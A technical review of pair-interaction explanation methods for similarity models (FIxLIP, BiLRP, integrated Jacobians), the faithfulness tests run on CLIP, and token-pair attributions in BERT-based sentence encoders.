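Neither index divides up the similarity score. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the Shapley values of the single players already add up to the whole rise in the score, so adding the pair interactions gives the wrong total unless they sum to zero. Their index, Faith-Shap, gives the correct total by fitting scores for single players and pairs jointly to the payoffs. FIxLIP also computes its scores by fitting.

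### What FIxLIP fits

In FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues mask an image patch by setting its pixels to zero after normalisation, which replaces it with an average colour. They mask text tokens by switching off the encoder's attention to them, and leave the special tokens that mark the start, the end and the padding untouched. The score they explain is the cosine multiplied by a constant that the model learned in training, about 100 for CLIP, so FIxLIP's values are on a larger scale than cosines.

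The method then approximates the payoff of every coalition by a sum of a constant, one term per visible player and one term per visible pair:

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

It chooses these terms to minimise the squared error over all coalitions, weighted by how likely each one is if every player is visible with probability p:

$$\sum_{M \subseteq N} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\big(\nu(M) - \hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

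The pair terms e_ij of the best fit equal the weighted Banzhaf interactions. The terms e_i are the main effects of single patches and words.

In the three-player dog game, the payoff depends on all three players at once, but the formula has no terms beyond pairs. With p = 0.5, the fit gives each single player 0.25, each word–patch pair 0.5, the pair of patches −0.5 and the constant −0.125. No player can raise the score alone, so the main effects of 0.25 appear only because the fit approximates a three-way effect with lower-order terms. The terms add up to 1.125, although the true score is 1. With p = 0.7 they add up to 1.027, because the fit then puts more weight on nearly complete inputs. Baniecki and colleagues name the restriction to pairs as a limitation. In one photograph of a street sign, they found strong links between two patches of the same printed word and the caption token "town",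 which they suspect is a three-way interaction.

### Reusing encoder runs

If CLIP divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and the caption has ten tokens, there are 59 players and about 6 × 10¹⁷ coalitions. FIxLIP therefore samples masks at random and fits the terms to their scores. The plain version runs both encoders for each sampled mask and gets one score from each pair of runs.

Banzhaf weights treat every player independently, so the image masks and caption masks can be drawn separately. FIxLIP encodes each masked image and each masked caption once, then computes the similarity of every image-caption pair. Each similarity takes very little compute because it is a dot product of two stored vectors. For a budget of 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) scores, the default split for 49 patches and 10 tokens is roughly 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions, or about 7,400 encoder runs. For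 an encoder with 512 embedding entries, BiLRP needs 1,024 backward passes, and integrated Jacobians with 50 steps need 51,200.

The 2.1 million scores are not independent, since each masked image appears in 300 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this reuse leaves their estimate of the fitting error unbiased but can increase its variance. In the worst case their bound allows, the estimate in this example is only as precise as one from about 280 independent scores, and in the best case it is as precise as one from 2.1 million. Where a real model falls in this range depends on how the error varies with the image masks and the text masks.

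On SigLIP-2, a more recent image–text encoder, reusing runs made the model computations more than 20 times faster, but the whole procedure only about five times faster, because drawing the masks and solving the least-squares problem also take time. Baniecki and colleagues used 2²¹ scores for the Banzhaf version and 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) for a Shapley version, which cannot reuse runs in this way, and the two took about equally long. They report that heatmap methods usually take about one second. Their reported experiments took about 16 days in total on a cluster with 16 A100 graphics processors.

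This saving is one of two reasons they give for preferring Banzhaf to Shapley. Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible players across both inputs, and nobody knows whether they can be split into separate distributions for image and text. The other reason is that the user can choose, through p, how much of the input usually stays visible.

Finer grids produce too many pairs. With 196 patches and 30 tokens there are 25,425, so FIxLIP either keeps only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a token, or first ranks the players by a single-player score that takes less compute and fits interactions among the top 72, which makes 2,556 pairs. Ranking can discard players with strong interactions, because a patch whose positive and negative interactions cancel has a single-player score near zero. In the small ReLU network, feature x₂ had a heatmap share of zero for the same reason, despite matches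 of −4 and +4.

### What the scores mean beside those of BiLRP

| | BiLRP | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the model | Activations and weights | Derivatives | Similarity scores |
| Pairs across the two inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs within one input | No | No | Yes |
| Terms for single features | No | No | Yes |
| Total of all terms | The score, for encoders without biases | The four-term difference | Roughly the score, including the constant |
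| User's choices | γ | References, layer, number of steps | Mask values, p |

If the entire image is one player and the entire caption the other, FIxLIP's only interaction equals the sum of the entries in the integrated-Jacobian matrix, with the masked inputs as references. The methods differ when they divide the inputs further. Integrated Jacobians split the total among patch–word pairs. In the three-player dog game, they would assign 0.5 each to word–head and word–body if the encoder treats the two patches alike, and no entry would show that the patches duplicate each other. FIxLIP represents this duplication as a negative interaction between head and body.

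For cosine scores, FIxLIP also detects features that make two inputs less similar. When encoder A compared a photograph of a wheel and a logo with one of only a wheel, the pair matrix gave the logo no share, although removing it raises the cosine from 0.71 to 1. In the masking game, the interaction between the logo and the other photograph's wheel is 0.71 − 1 = −0.29 when the first wheel is visible and zero when it is masked, counting any comparison with a blank photograph as zero. With p = 0.5, the pair gets the average, −0.15, so a user can see that removing the logo would improve the match.

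Main effects also contain information that cross-input pairs lack. Baniecki and colleagues show a photograph of an elephant and a small white bird, with a caption that mentions both. The word "elephant" has a positive main effect and positive interactions with the patches that show the elephant. The word "bird" is linked to the one patch with the bird, but its main effect is negative, so the caption could match the photograph better without it. A drawing with only cross-input pairs would show the link but not the negative main effect. Baniecki and colleagues suspect that leaving out main effects explains why the integrated-Jacobian method ranked masked inputs less accurately than FIxLIP in their tests.

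FIxLIP's terms also give a heatmap. Each player's score is its main effect plus p times the sum of its interactions, because its partner in each interaction is visible with probability p. In the three-player dog game with p = 0.5, the word scores 0.75 and each patch 0.25.

An interaction of 0.5 means that two parts together add 0.5 more to the score than they do separately, averaged over many incomplete versions of the inputs. It is not the pair's share of the original score in BiLRP's sense. In the dog game, for example, the three pair terms add up to 0.5 while the score is 1.

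### Masked inputs and the training data

CLIP learned from whole photographs and captions. A photograph with half its patches masked, or a caption with half its words missing, is unlike almost anything in its training data, so the score may partly reflect the encoder's response to the masking itself. This objection applies to every method that removes parts of an input. It applies less to BiLRP, which runs the encoder only on the real inputs. Integrated Jacobians with a black reference image run the encoder on darkened copies, which are also unusual but keep the whole scene.

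Baniecki and colleagues accept the objection and reply that the user can choose p above 0.5, which favours masks that leave most of the input in place. They also found that a fit with p = 0.7 predicted scores for the sparser masks of p = 0.3 much better than a fit with p = 0.3 predicted scores for the fuller masks of p = 0.7, and they take this as support for a high p.

The reply only partly resolves the problem. With 49 patches and 10 tokens, p = 0.7 still hides about 15 patches and three tokens on average, and the chance that a random mask leaves everything visible is below one in a billion. The original pair of inputs, whose score the user wants to understand, therefore has practically no influence on the fit. A higher p would bring the masked inputs closer to the original, but measuring an interaction also requires cases in which both players are hidden. These make up 9% of masks at p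 = 0.7 and only 0.25% at p = 0.95. The test with different values of p shows that the fitted formula carries over from one kind of mask to another, but it does not show whether the encoder's scores for masked inputs are a good guide to how it treats complete ones.

Masking text is also difficult because CLIP-style encoders split rare words into fragments. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. BiomedCLIP splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so a mask that hides only "dle" produces a meaningless caption. Long captions also made the fit unstable. For two captions of more than 30 words, with a budget of 50,000 masks, the adjusted R², which measures how well the formula fits after a penalty for its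 number of terms, fell below zero.

Their remedy is to treat each phrase, as found by a grammar parser, as one player, so that a mask hides or shows all its tokens together. This raised the adjusted R² on long captions considerably, partly because fewer players mean a smaller penalty. On those captions, however, the ungrouped version was slightly better at finding the parts whose removal changed the score most. Rymarski and colleagues attribute this to the model's scattered reliance on adverbs and background, which grouping smooths over. If so, a user checking for spurious matches has a reason to run the ungrouped version too, since grouping can obscure the model's reliance on irrelevant words.

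## Testing whether a pair explanation is faithful to the model

BiLRP, integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP can give different results for the same two inputs, and each has settings that also change its result. Choosing among them requires a test of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the encoder computes. An explanation can satisfy conservation or be plausible without being faithful, but people often check those properties instead because they are easier to judge.

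### Correct totals and sensible pictures

A pair explanation can satisfy conservation, meaning that its values add up to the similarity score, without being faithful to the model. Suppose two photographs have a similarity score of 0.8, and a 7 × 7 grid divides each into patches, which gives 2,401 patch pairs. A matrix with 0.8/2,401 in every cell adds up to the score exactly for every encoder that returns 0.8, because conservation constrains only the sum of the 2,401 values. A wrong total is more informative than a correct one, because it shows that biases or the reference input account for part of the score.

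How plausible an explanation looks depends on what the viewer expects. Encoder B from the wheel-and-logo example matches the wheel in one photograph with the logo in the other, and its correct pair matrix has 0.25 in the wheel-logo cell. A user who expects wheels to match wheels would prefer encoder A's matrix, which is wrong for B. Baniecki and colleagues show a real case in which the strongest link connects the caption token "doll" with an image patch that contains the printed word "dollar". The link may be an error in the explanation or the real reason for the score, and a viewer cannot tell which by looking at the picture.

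### A test with known answers

For most networks, nobody knows the correct explanation. Eberle and colleagues therefore wrote a short program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits. The correct explanation of its output is the set of matching digits. They then trained a network to reproduce the count as the dot product of two embeddings.

The network received each digit as ten nonnegative numbers, and the vectors for different digits were correlated to keep the task from being too simple. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 entries. After 10,000 training steps, its mean squared error was about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.03 matches. Eberle and colleagues argue that the network and the program then compute the same function, so their explanations should agree.

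A sequence has 60 input numbers, so each method produced 60 × 60 = 3,600 shares. Pooling them gave a 6 × 6 matrix with one cell for each pair of digits. Each method's score was the cosine similarity between this matrix and the true matches, averaged over many examples.

| Method | Share of a pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (x_i x′_j)² | Did not separate matching digits from the others |
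| Curvature | (∂²y/∂x_i∂x′_j)² | No better than saliency |
| Hessian × Product | x_i x′_j · ∂²y/∂x_i∂x′_j | Much closer to the true matches, with some false negative shares |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.09 | Propagation rule | Closest to the true matches, with far fewer negative shares |

This is good evidence that BiLRP can recover a simple matching rule, but the test has several gaps.

The correct answer describes how the program computes the count, and the network may compute the same count differently. If it does, some of the negative shares from Hessian × Product could accurately describe the network, and a larger γ would bring the matrix closer to the program by smoothing them away. The network and the program agree only on inputs made of digit vectors, but derivatives also depend on the network's behavior near those inputs, where the program defines no output.

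Eberle and colleagues could choose γ for the digit network by comparing each result with the true matches, a comparison that is impossible for a real encoder. The value they chose, 0.09, did not carry over even to their own VGG-16 model. The digit network is also much smaller than VGG-16, and its training data contained no misleading feature like a logo or a source tag. A good score on digits therefore doesn't show that BiLRP would find a Clever Hans match in a photograph.

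The baselines were also weak. The saliency formula does not use the network, and both it and curvature square their values, so neither can produce negative shares. The comparison included no first-order method, and integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP did not exist yet.

### Why nobody can delete a single pair

Editing an input removes a feature and every pair that contains it, so a test on a real encoder can't delete just one pair and check whether the score falls by that pair's share. For example, cutting the logo out of the first photograph removes the whole logo row of the pair matrix. For encoder B, this lowers the score by 0.5, the sum of the logo–logo and logo–wheel shares.

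The four-term difference solves this problem when the references are the inputs themselves with one region missing, region I from the first and region J from the second. It starts from the original score, subtracts the score with only I missing and the score with only J missing, and adds back the score with both missing. If the score is bilinear, meaning that it is a sum of terms M_ij x_i x′_j, and removal sets features to zero, the result is exactly the part that belongs to the two regions:

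$$\Delta_{IJ} = \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{j \in J} M_{ij}\, x_i\, x'_j$$

For encoder B and the two logos, the difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is the share in the pair matrix. For encoder A it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is also correct.

Deep encoders are not bilinear. The small encoder from the BiLRP example, with embedding entries x₁ + x₂ and max(0, x₁ − 0.5·x₂), shows what changes. For the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), whose score is 6.75, removing features one at a time and in pairs gives:

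| Pair | Four-term difference | BiLRP, γ = 0 | BiLRP, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x′₁ | 2.75 | 4 | 3.14 |
| x₁ and x′₂ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| x₂ and x′₁ | 1.25 | 1 | 1.71 |
| x₂ and x′₂ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Sum | 6 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The differences add up to 6, so no matrix that conserves the score can match all four. Here the matrix for γ = 1 comes closer, with a total gap of 1.18 against 1.75 for γ = 0. Conservation and accurate prediction of removals can therefore conflict in a nonlinear encoder, and a user has to decide which one matters.

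This test takes little computation, because the four terms again factor into a dot product of two changes in embedding. The same holds for a cosine if the embeddings are scaled to length one. If each photograph has 49 patches, computing all 2,401 differences takes 50 encoder runs per photograph (one for the original and one for each masked patch).

Removing features tests their effect only while everything else stays in place, so a logo that appears twice can look unimportant because the other copy remains. The result also depends on what replaces the removed region, since a grey square is itself a new feature.

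### Insertion and deletion on both inputs

Insertion and deletion curves test a whole explanation instead of one cell. For a classifier, a researcher removes pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the output falls, or adds them to a blank image and records how quickly it rises. Baniecki and colleagues extend the procedure to explanations with pair terms.

In their version, an explanation predicts a score for every subset of visible patches and words. For each size k, a search finds the subset with the highest predicted score and the subset with the lowest. The encoder then scores both subsets. The metric, called the area between the insertion and deletion curves, adds up the differences over all k:

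$$\sum_k \big(\nu(M_{\max,k}) - \nu(M_{\min,k})\big)$$

Here ν is the encoder's real score. For a heatmap, the two subsets are the k features with the largest values and the k with the smallest. A random explanation has an expected area of zero.

A small example shows why this test can detect pairing. Suppose a photograph has an elephant patch and a bird patch, its caption has the words "elephant" and "bird", and each correct word–patch pair adds 0.5 to the score when both of its features are visible. All four features are equally important, so a heatmap gives them equal values. With two features visible, the score is 0.5 for "elephant" and the elephant patch, but 0 for "elephant" and the bird patch. A pair explanation identifies both the high-scoring and the low-scoring subset, and gets an area of 0.5. A heatmap gets 0 however its ties are broken, because its top two and bottom two features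 always have the same score.

On real inputs, the subsets can also change completely from one size to the next. For one restaurant photograph, with 73% of the input removed, FIxLIP's lowest-scoring subset kept the caption's words about a man and a smiling child but hid their faces, and it scored below a fully masked input. The heatmap method's subset still contained the word "restaurant", which kept its score near that of the fully masked input.

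Baniecki and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 image–caption pairs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, using CLIP with a 7 × 7 grid of patches. FIxLIP outperformed integrated Jacobians and two heatmap methods built for CLIP-style models, GAME and Grad-ECLIP. It did better with p = 0.7 when less than half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more was missing. Its accuracy fell when the grid was finer.

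The FIxLIP paper measures the rank correlation between predicted and real scores for 1,000 random masks per input. The competing methods reached a correlation of only about 0.5. At each masking probability tested, the version of FIxLIP fitted with that probability did best.

These results support FIxLIP as a summary of how CLIP responds to masked inputs. As a ranking of methods they deserve some caution:

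- FIxLIP fits its terms to the scores of masked inputs, and both tests measure scores of inputs masked in the same way. Integrated Jacobians never see these masks.
- Grad-ECLIP explains the image and the caption separately. Ranking patches and words in one list requires a common scale, which such heatmaps may lack.
- The 1,000 pairs were those with the highest similarity scores in the test set, so the results say little about mediocre or mistaken matches.

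Shapley and Banzhaf values are the fairest first-order baselines because they describe the same masking game without pair terms. Baniecki and colleagues report that FIxLIP also improves on them. Some improvement is expected, since a formula with extra terms can fit the scores at least as well as one without them, but the elephant and bird example shows that pair terms can add real information.

### Deletion in one input at a time

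Moeller and colleagues ran a different perturbation test on integrated Jacobians. They removed or inserted image patches in order of attribution while keeping the caption intact, then did the same to the caption's tokens while keeping the image intact. The table gives the areas under the curves on COCO for OpenAI's original CLIP. Lower values are better for deletion and higher values for insertion.

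| Method | Image deletion | Image insertion | Text deletion | Text insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| ITSM, late hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| ITSM, output layer | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

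ITSM multiplies each patch's vector by each token's vector. InteractionLIME fits a bilinear formula to the scores of masked inputs. Integrated Jacobians clearly did best on images, but on text they did only slightly better than InteractionLIME. For a second CLIP model, trained on the public LAION collection and then fine-tuned on COCO, InteractionLIME did better on both text measures.

For images, every baseline in the table is close to random order or worse, so beating them shows little. InteractionLIME may also have been at a disadvantage. Its code was not public, so Moeller and colleagues reimplemented it and found it sensitive to its settings. They suspect that 1,000 masked samples were enough for about ten caption tokens but too few for about 200 image patches.

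A more basic weakness is that the test uses only the row sums of the pair matrix. It orders the patches by adding up each patch's row over the whole caption, so two matrices with equal row sums get the same result even if they link the patches to different words. Encoder A's matrix would pass the test as an explanation of encoder B. The row sums form a heatmap over the patches, but the comparison includes no heatmap method, so the test provides no evidence that second-order attribution is better than first-order.

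Moeller and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that deletion produces inputs unlike the training data. Their answer was to create complete but false captions by replacing one object with another. They applied this to 100 COCO examples that they edited by hand and to a set of captions generated from templates. The table shows how often the similarity score fell, and how often the attribution between the object's word and its region fell:

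| Captions | Score fell | Word–region attribution fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, edited by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Generated from templates | 89.1% | 74.1% |

This test comes closer to testing a single pair, and all its captions are normal sentences. But it checks only the direction of the change. In at least 15% of the template cases, the score fell but the attribution to the region did not. Other word–region pairs may have lowered the score, or the attribution may have missed the change.

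### The pointing game

In the pointing game, an explanation scores a point when its most important patch lies on the object a person would name. With a pair matrix, a researcher can select one word of the caption and check the patches linked to it. Moeller and colleagues did this for about 3,500 COCO pairs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch with the largest share was inside the box in 79.0% of cases with integrated Jacobians, 54.6% with Interaction-CAM and 34.9% with InteractionLIME.

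Baniecki and colleagues built a harder version by joining four ImageNet photographs into one image, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. The caption named one, two, three or all four of the objects. For each word, an explanation gets credit for positive interactions with the right photograph and for negative interactions with the others. The score is the credited part of the total absolute interaction. Each value below is an average over 500 images for CLIP with a 7 × 7 grid:

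| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME (heatmap) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP (heatmap) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (heatmap) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that first-order methods fail this check, but the columns for two to four objects don't measure how good the heatmaps are. A first-order heatmap has one value per patch, whichever word the user selects. If it spreads positive values evenly over k named objects, only 1/k of the heat is on the right one, which gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 for two, three and four objects. GAME and Grad-ECLIP score close to these values, so they may have found the named objects but had no way to show which object each word refers to. A user could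 get a separate map for "cat" by using that word alone as the caption, but the experiment did not test this.

The column for one object gives the fairest comparison, because a heatmap and a pair explanation then have the same task, and the differences there are much smaller. FIxLIP scores highest at 0.83, followed by integrated Jacobians at 0.73, Shapley values at 0.70 and Grad-ECLIP at 0.68, with standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.20. On CLIP with a finer 14 × 14 grid, Grad-ECLIP (0.72) and integrated Jacobians (0.73) are nearly equal.

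The scoring formula also favours methods that produce negative values. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random baseline, which is correct for values that are all positive. Under their definition, values with random signs would score about 0.5, and a matrix with only negative interactions would score about 0.75. The pair methods still score well above 0.5, but their margin over chance is smaller than the 0.25 baseline implies.

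The best value of p in FIxLIP depended on the model. With the 7 × 7 grid, p = 0.7 was slightly better than p = 0.5, but with the 14 × 14 grid, p = 0.5 was better in every column, by up to 0.06. As with γ in BiLRP, a value tuned on one encoder may not suit another.

The pointing game measures plausibility, because its correct answers come from people. If an encoder recognises a surfboard by the sea around it, a faithful explanation should score low. A low score can mean that the explanation is poor or that the encoder uses the surroundings. Both research teams use the same kind of score to compare explanation methods and to compare encoders. Baniecki and colleagues, for example, find that SigLIP-2 can be "more faithfully explained" than CLIP, with 0.90 against 0.83 for one object. The gap could equally mean that SigLIP-2 matches words to objects more cleanly and that the two explanations do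 not differ in faithfulness.

Integrated Jacobians beat FIxLIP in the pointing game with two or more objects but did worse on insertion and deletion. A user who wants to see which image region a word is linked to may therefore prefer integrated Jacobians, while one who wants to predict the effect of masking has reason to prefer FIxLIP.

### Doubts about attribution in general

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Some popular methods produced nearly the same heatmap both times, so their heatmaps could not be explaining what the network had learned.

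The check applies directly to pair explanations. The saliency formula in the digit test would fail because it multiplies the inputs and never uses the weights. BiLRP multiplies LRP heatmaps, so if those heatmaps barely change when the upper layers' weights are randomized, the pair matrix will barely change either.

Pair explanations also need the check for a reason that does not apply to heatmaps. For example, an encoder might multiply its input by a random matrix with 100 rows. The columns of such a matrix are nearly at right angles to each other, so a pixel paired with the same pixel in the other photograph gets about ten times the share of a typical other pair. For two nearly identical photographs, this untrained encoder would therefore produce lines from eye to eye and from wheel to wheel. The drawing looks convincing, but it reflects the photographs and not anything the encoder has learned.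 Comparing an encoder's drawing with one from a randomly initialised encoder would reveal this.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible classes of models, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small change in a feature would raise the output. The result covers methods whose shares add up to the change in the output and whose shares for a sum of two models equal the sums of their shares for each model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

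Integrated Jacobians have the same two properties, with entries that sum to the four-term difference. The theorems do not automatically carry over to pair matrices, which contain more information than heatmaps, but they do apply when the second input has a single feature y and the score is g(x)·y. The pair matrix then has one column, which is the integrated-gradients heatmap of g multiplied by y.

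Three functions of one feature show how little a share can reveal. Take x = 1 and y = 1, with references of 0:

| Function g(x) | Pair share | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The share is 1 each time, but lowering x slightly can reduce the score, leave it unchanged or raise it. Here the share does determine the effect of moving x all the way to its reference. With several features, it doesn't determine even that, because the effect of removing one feature can depend on the others.

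Moeller and colleagues cite the theorems as a reason for caution about their own CLIP results, especially claims about what would happen if a feature were different. The theorems don't rule out methods that answer a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating that question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To test whether a logo affects the similarity of photographs, for example, one can insert it into them and measure the change.

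### Whether the methods agree

Agreement between methods supports an explanation if the methods are likely to fail in different ways, but some are too closely related for that. For example, BiLRP with γ = 0 matches Hessian × Product in any ReLU encoder without biases, so the two count as one result.

The pointing results show that the methods often choose different top patches for the same word and photograph. The top patch lay inside the box in 79.0% of cases with integrated Jacobians and in 54.6% with Interaction-CAM, so the two must have chosen different patches in at least 24.4% of cases. These two methods differ only in their integration steps and references, so those settings alone account for the disagreement. Integrated Jacobians and InteractionLIME must have chosen different patches in at least 44.1% of cases.

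These figures count only the top patch, and the disagreement could be larger because two methods can both miss the box but choose different patches. The figures also come from CLIP, where matching words to regions makes the answers easy to check. For two photographs, no boxes show which patches should match, so a disagreement is harder to judge. The four-term difference for the disputed regions is then a practical way to decide between the methods. It needs only one edited copy of each photograph, and it measures how the encoder itself responds to removing exactly those two regions.

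## Token pairs in sentence and retrieval embeddings

Text encoders are a good place to see what pair explanations find, because the rows and columns of the pair matrix are words, and a reader can usually tell which words in two sentences should match. This is often unclear for patches in two photographs. Most text encoders are transformers, and BiLRP needs some changes to work on them.

### From token vectors to one embedding

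Each layer of a transformer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the encoder reduces these vectors to one embedding of fixed length, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages them. BERT, a Google language model on which many sentence encoders build, puts a start marker before each text and an end marker after it, and some encoders use only the start marker's final vector as the embedding. Vasileiou and Eberle also use a weighted average in which an attention step sets the weights.

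With mean pooling, a dot-product score splits over token pairs without any further method. If h_i are the n final token vectors of one text and h′_j the m final token vectors of the other, then

$$y = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i,j} h_i \cdot h'_j$$

Each term belongs to one pair of tokens, but the vector at each position also contains information from the rest of the sentence. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians can attribute the score to the tokens' input embeddings or to an earlier layer's vectors, and still give one number per pair of tokens.

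Möller and colleagues show a matrix for two sentences about coffee. It relates "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and matches "coffee" with "coffee".

### Attention and layer normalisation

An attention head computes each output vector as a weighted sum of input vectors:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i$$

The weights p_ij also depend on the inputs, because the head computes them by comparing token vectors. The derivative of y_j therefore includes the change in x_i and the change in the weights, and Gradient × Input counts both. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shares at the input then differ from those at the output by a term that measures how the comparison scores vary together with the token vectors. This term is unlikely to be zero, since the scores are computed from those same vectors.

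Layer normalisation is a bigger problem. It subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that only a fraction ε/(ε + Var[x]) of the relevance survives this step. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this is about one part in 100,000. The relevance is lost because scaling the activations up or down barely changes the output. The cosine's Gradient × Input shares add up to zero for the same reason.

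Their remedy is to treat the attention weights p_ij and the denominator of the normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Each attention head then acts as a linear layer, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

A programmer only has to mark both quantities as constants and run ordinary Gradient × Input on the result. The model's predictions stay the same.

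To test this, Ali and colleagues replaced every token in a text with a blank, then restored the original words in order of relevance and recorded the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, the area under the resulting probability curve was 0.847 for Gradient × Input, 0.855 with only the attention weights held constant, 0.907 with only the normalisation held constant, and 0.908 with both. Nearly all of the gain came from the correction to layer normalisation.

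Vasileiou and Eberle compute their BiLRP heatmaps with these two changes. They add a rule for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and use LRP-0 everywhere else, so their BiLRP has no γ to choose. It would be identical to Hessian × Product in a ReLU network without biases, but the two differ in a transformer because Hessian × Product also differentiates the attention weights and the normalisation.

Conservation still holds only approximately because of the biases, and Ali and colleagues suspect that biases also cause the small gaps in their own sums. Vasileiou and Eberle took about two minutes to explain one sentence pair with 768-dimensional embeddings on a 12 GB GPU from 2016.

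### Checks on sentence encoders

For their main check, Vasileiou and Eberle adapted the digit test by Eberle and colleagues. They trained a BERT encoder on sentence pairs from the STS benchmark to predict how many nouns the two sentences share. The correct pair matrix links each shared noun to itself and has no other links. The explanations' average cosine similarity to this matrix was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for the products of token vectors and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. The products of token vectors scored higher than Hessian × Product even though they also linked identical tokens that were not nouns.

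The correct answer is less certain here than in the digit test. The digit network was almost exact, but the noun network had a mean squared error of 0.87 on new sentences, a typical error of about 0.9 nouns. Because the network does not count nouns exactly, part of the gap between 0.81 and 1 may accurately reflect its behavior.

Another check used ordinary similarity encoders. Starting from a masked sentence, Vasileiou and Eberle restored its tokens in order of relevance and measured how far the embedding still was from that of the full sentence. A smaller area under the curve means that the explanation found the important tokens sooner:

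| Encoder | Random order | Token vectors | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

SBERT is BERT trained further on sentence similarity, and SGPT is a similar encoder built on an open counterpart of GPT-3. BiLRP is best in every row of the table, though only by a little for SGPT. Like the deletion test on CLIP, this test uses only the row and column sums of the pair matrix, so it supports BiLRP's heatmaps but not its pairings. Only the noun test supports the pairings.

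### What the encoders match

Vasileiou and Eberle then explained all 1,379 test pairs of the STS benchmark, labelled each token with its part of speech and added up the shares for each combination. The table shows the largest positive totals and the rank correlation between each encoder's scores and human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Correlation | Largest positive totals |
|---|---|---|
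| BERT, start marker | 20.3 | Noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–end marker |
| BERT, mean pooling | 47.3 | End marker–end marker, noun–noun, noun–verb |
| SBERT, mean pooling | 84.7 | Noun–noun, noun–end marker, noun–verb |

The strongest link in BERT with mean pooling is between the two texts' end markers. Every text has an end marker, so this link is little evidence of what two sentences have in common. Training on similarity greatly weakened the link in SBERT.

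Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that a small set of interactions, mostly among nouns and verbs, does much to solve the task, and they suggest thinking of similarity as a "bag of interactions". This explanation is limited, because the worst and the best encoder in the table have the same top three combinations. The difference between their scores, 20.3 and 84.7, must therefore come from how much weight each combination gets or from which nouns the encoder pairs. Totals also favour common parts of speech. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged over occurrences instead, rare combinations stood out, such as "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no" in SBERT.

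The multilingual study used machine translations of the same benchmark. Correlations with human ratings were between 47.3 and 58.5 when both sentences were in the same language (English, German, Russian or Chinese), and fell to between 24.8 and 35.5 when a multilingual BERT compared sentences in different languages. In one sentence pair, BiLRP attributed the English similarity largely to the two occurrences of "eating". In the German version, "frisst" contributed less and the two articles "eine" contributed more. In the English–German part of the collection, noun–noun and verb–verb pairs had smaller shares when the two languages were mixed than when both sentences were English, which suggests that the model failed to connect nouns and verbs with their translations.

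Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that the German articles matter because they express quantity as well as grammar. A simpler explanation is that "eine" appears in both sentences and the encoder matches identical tokens. They found this kind of matching in encoders without similarity training.

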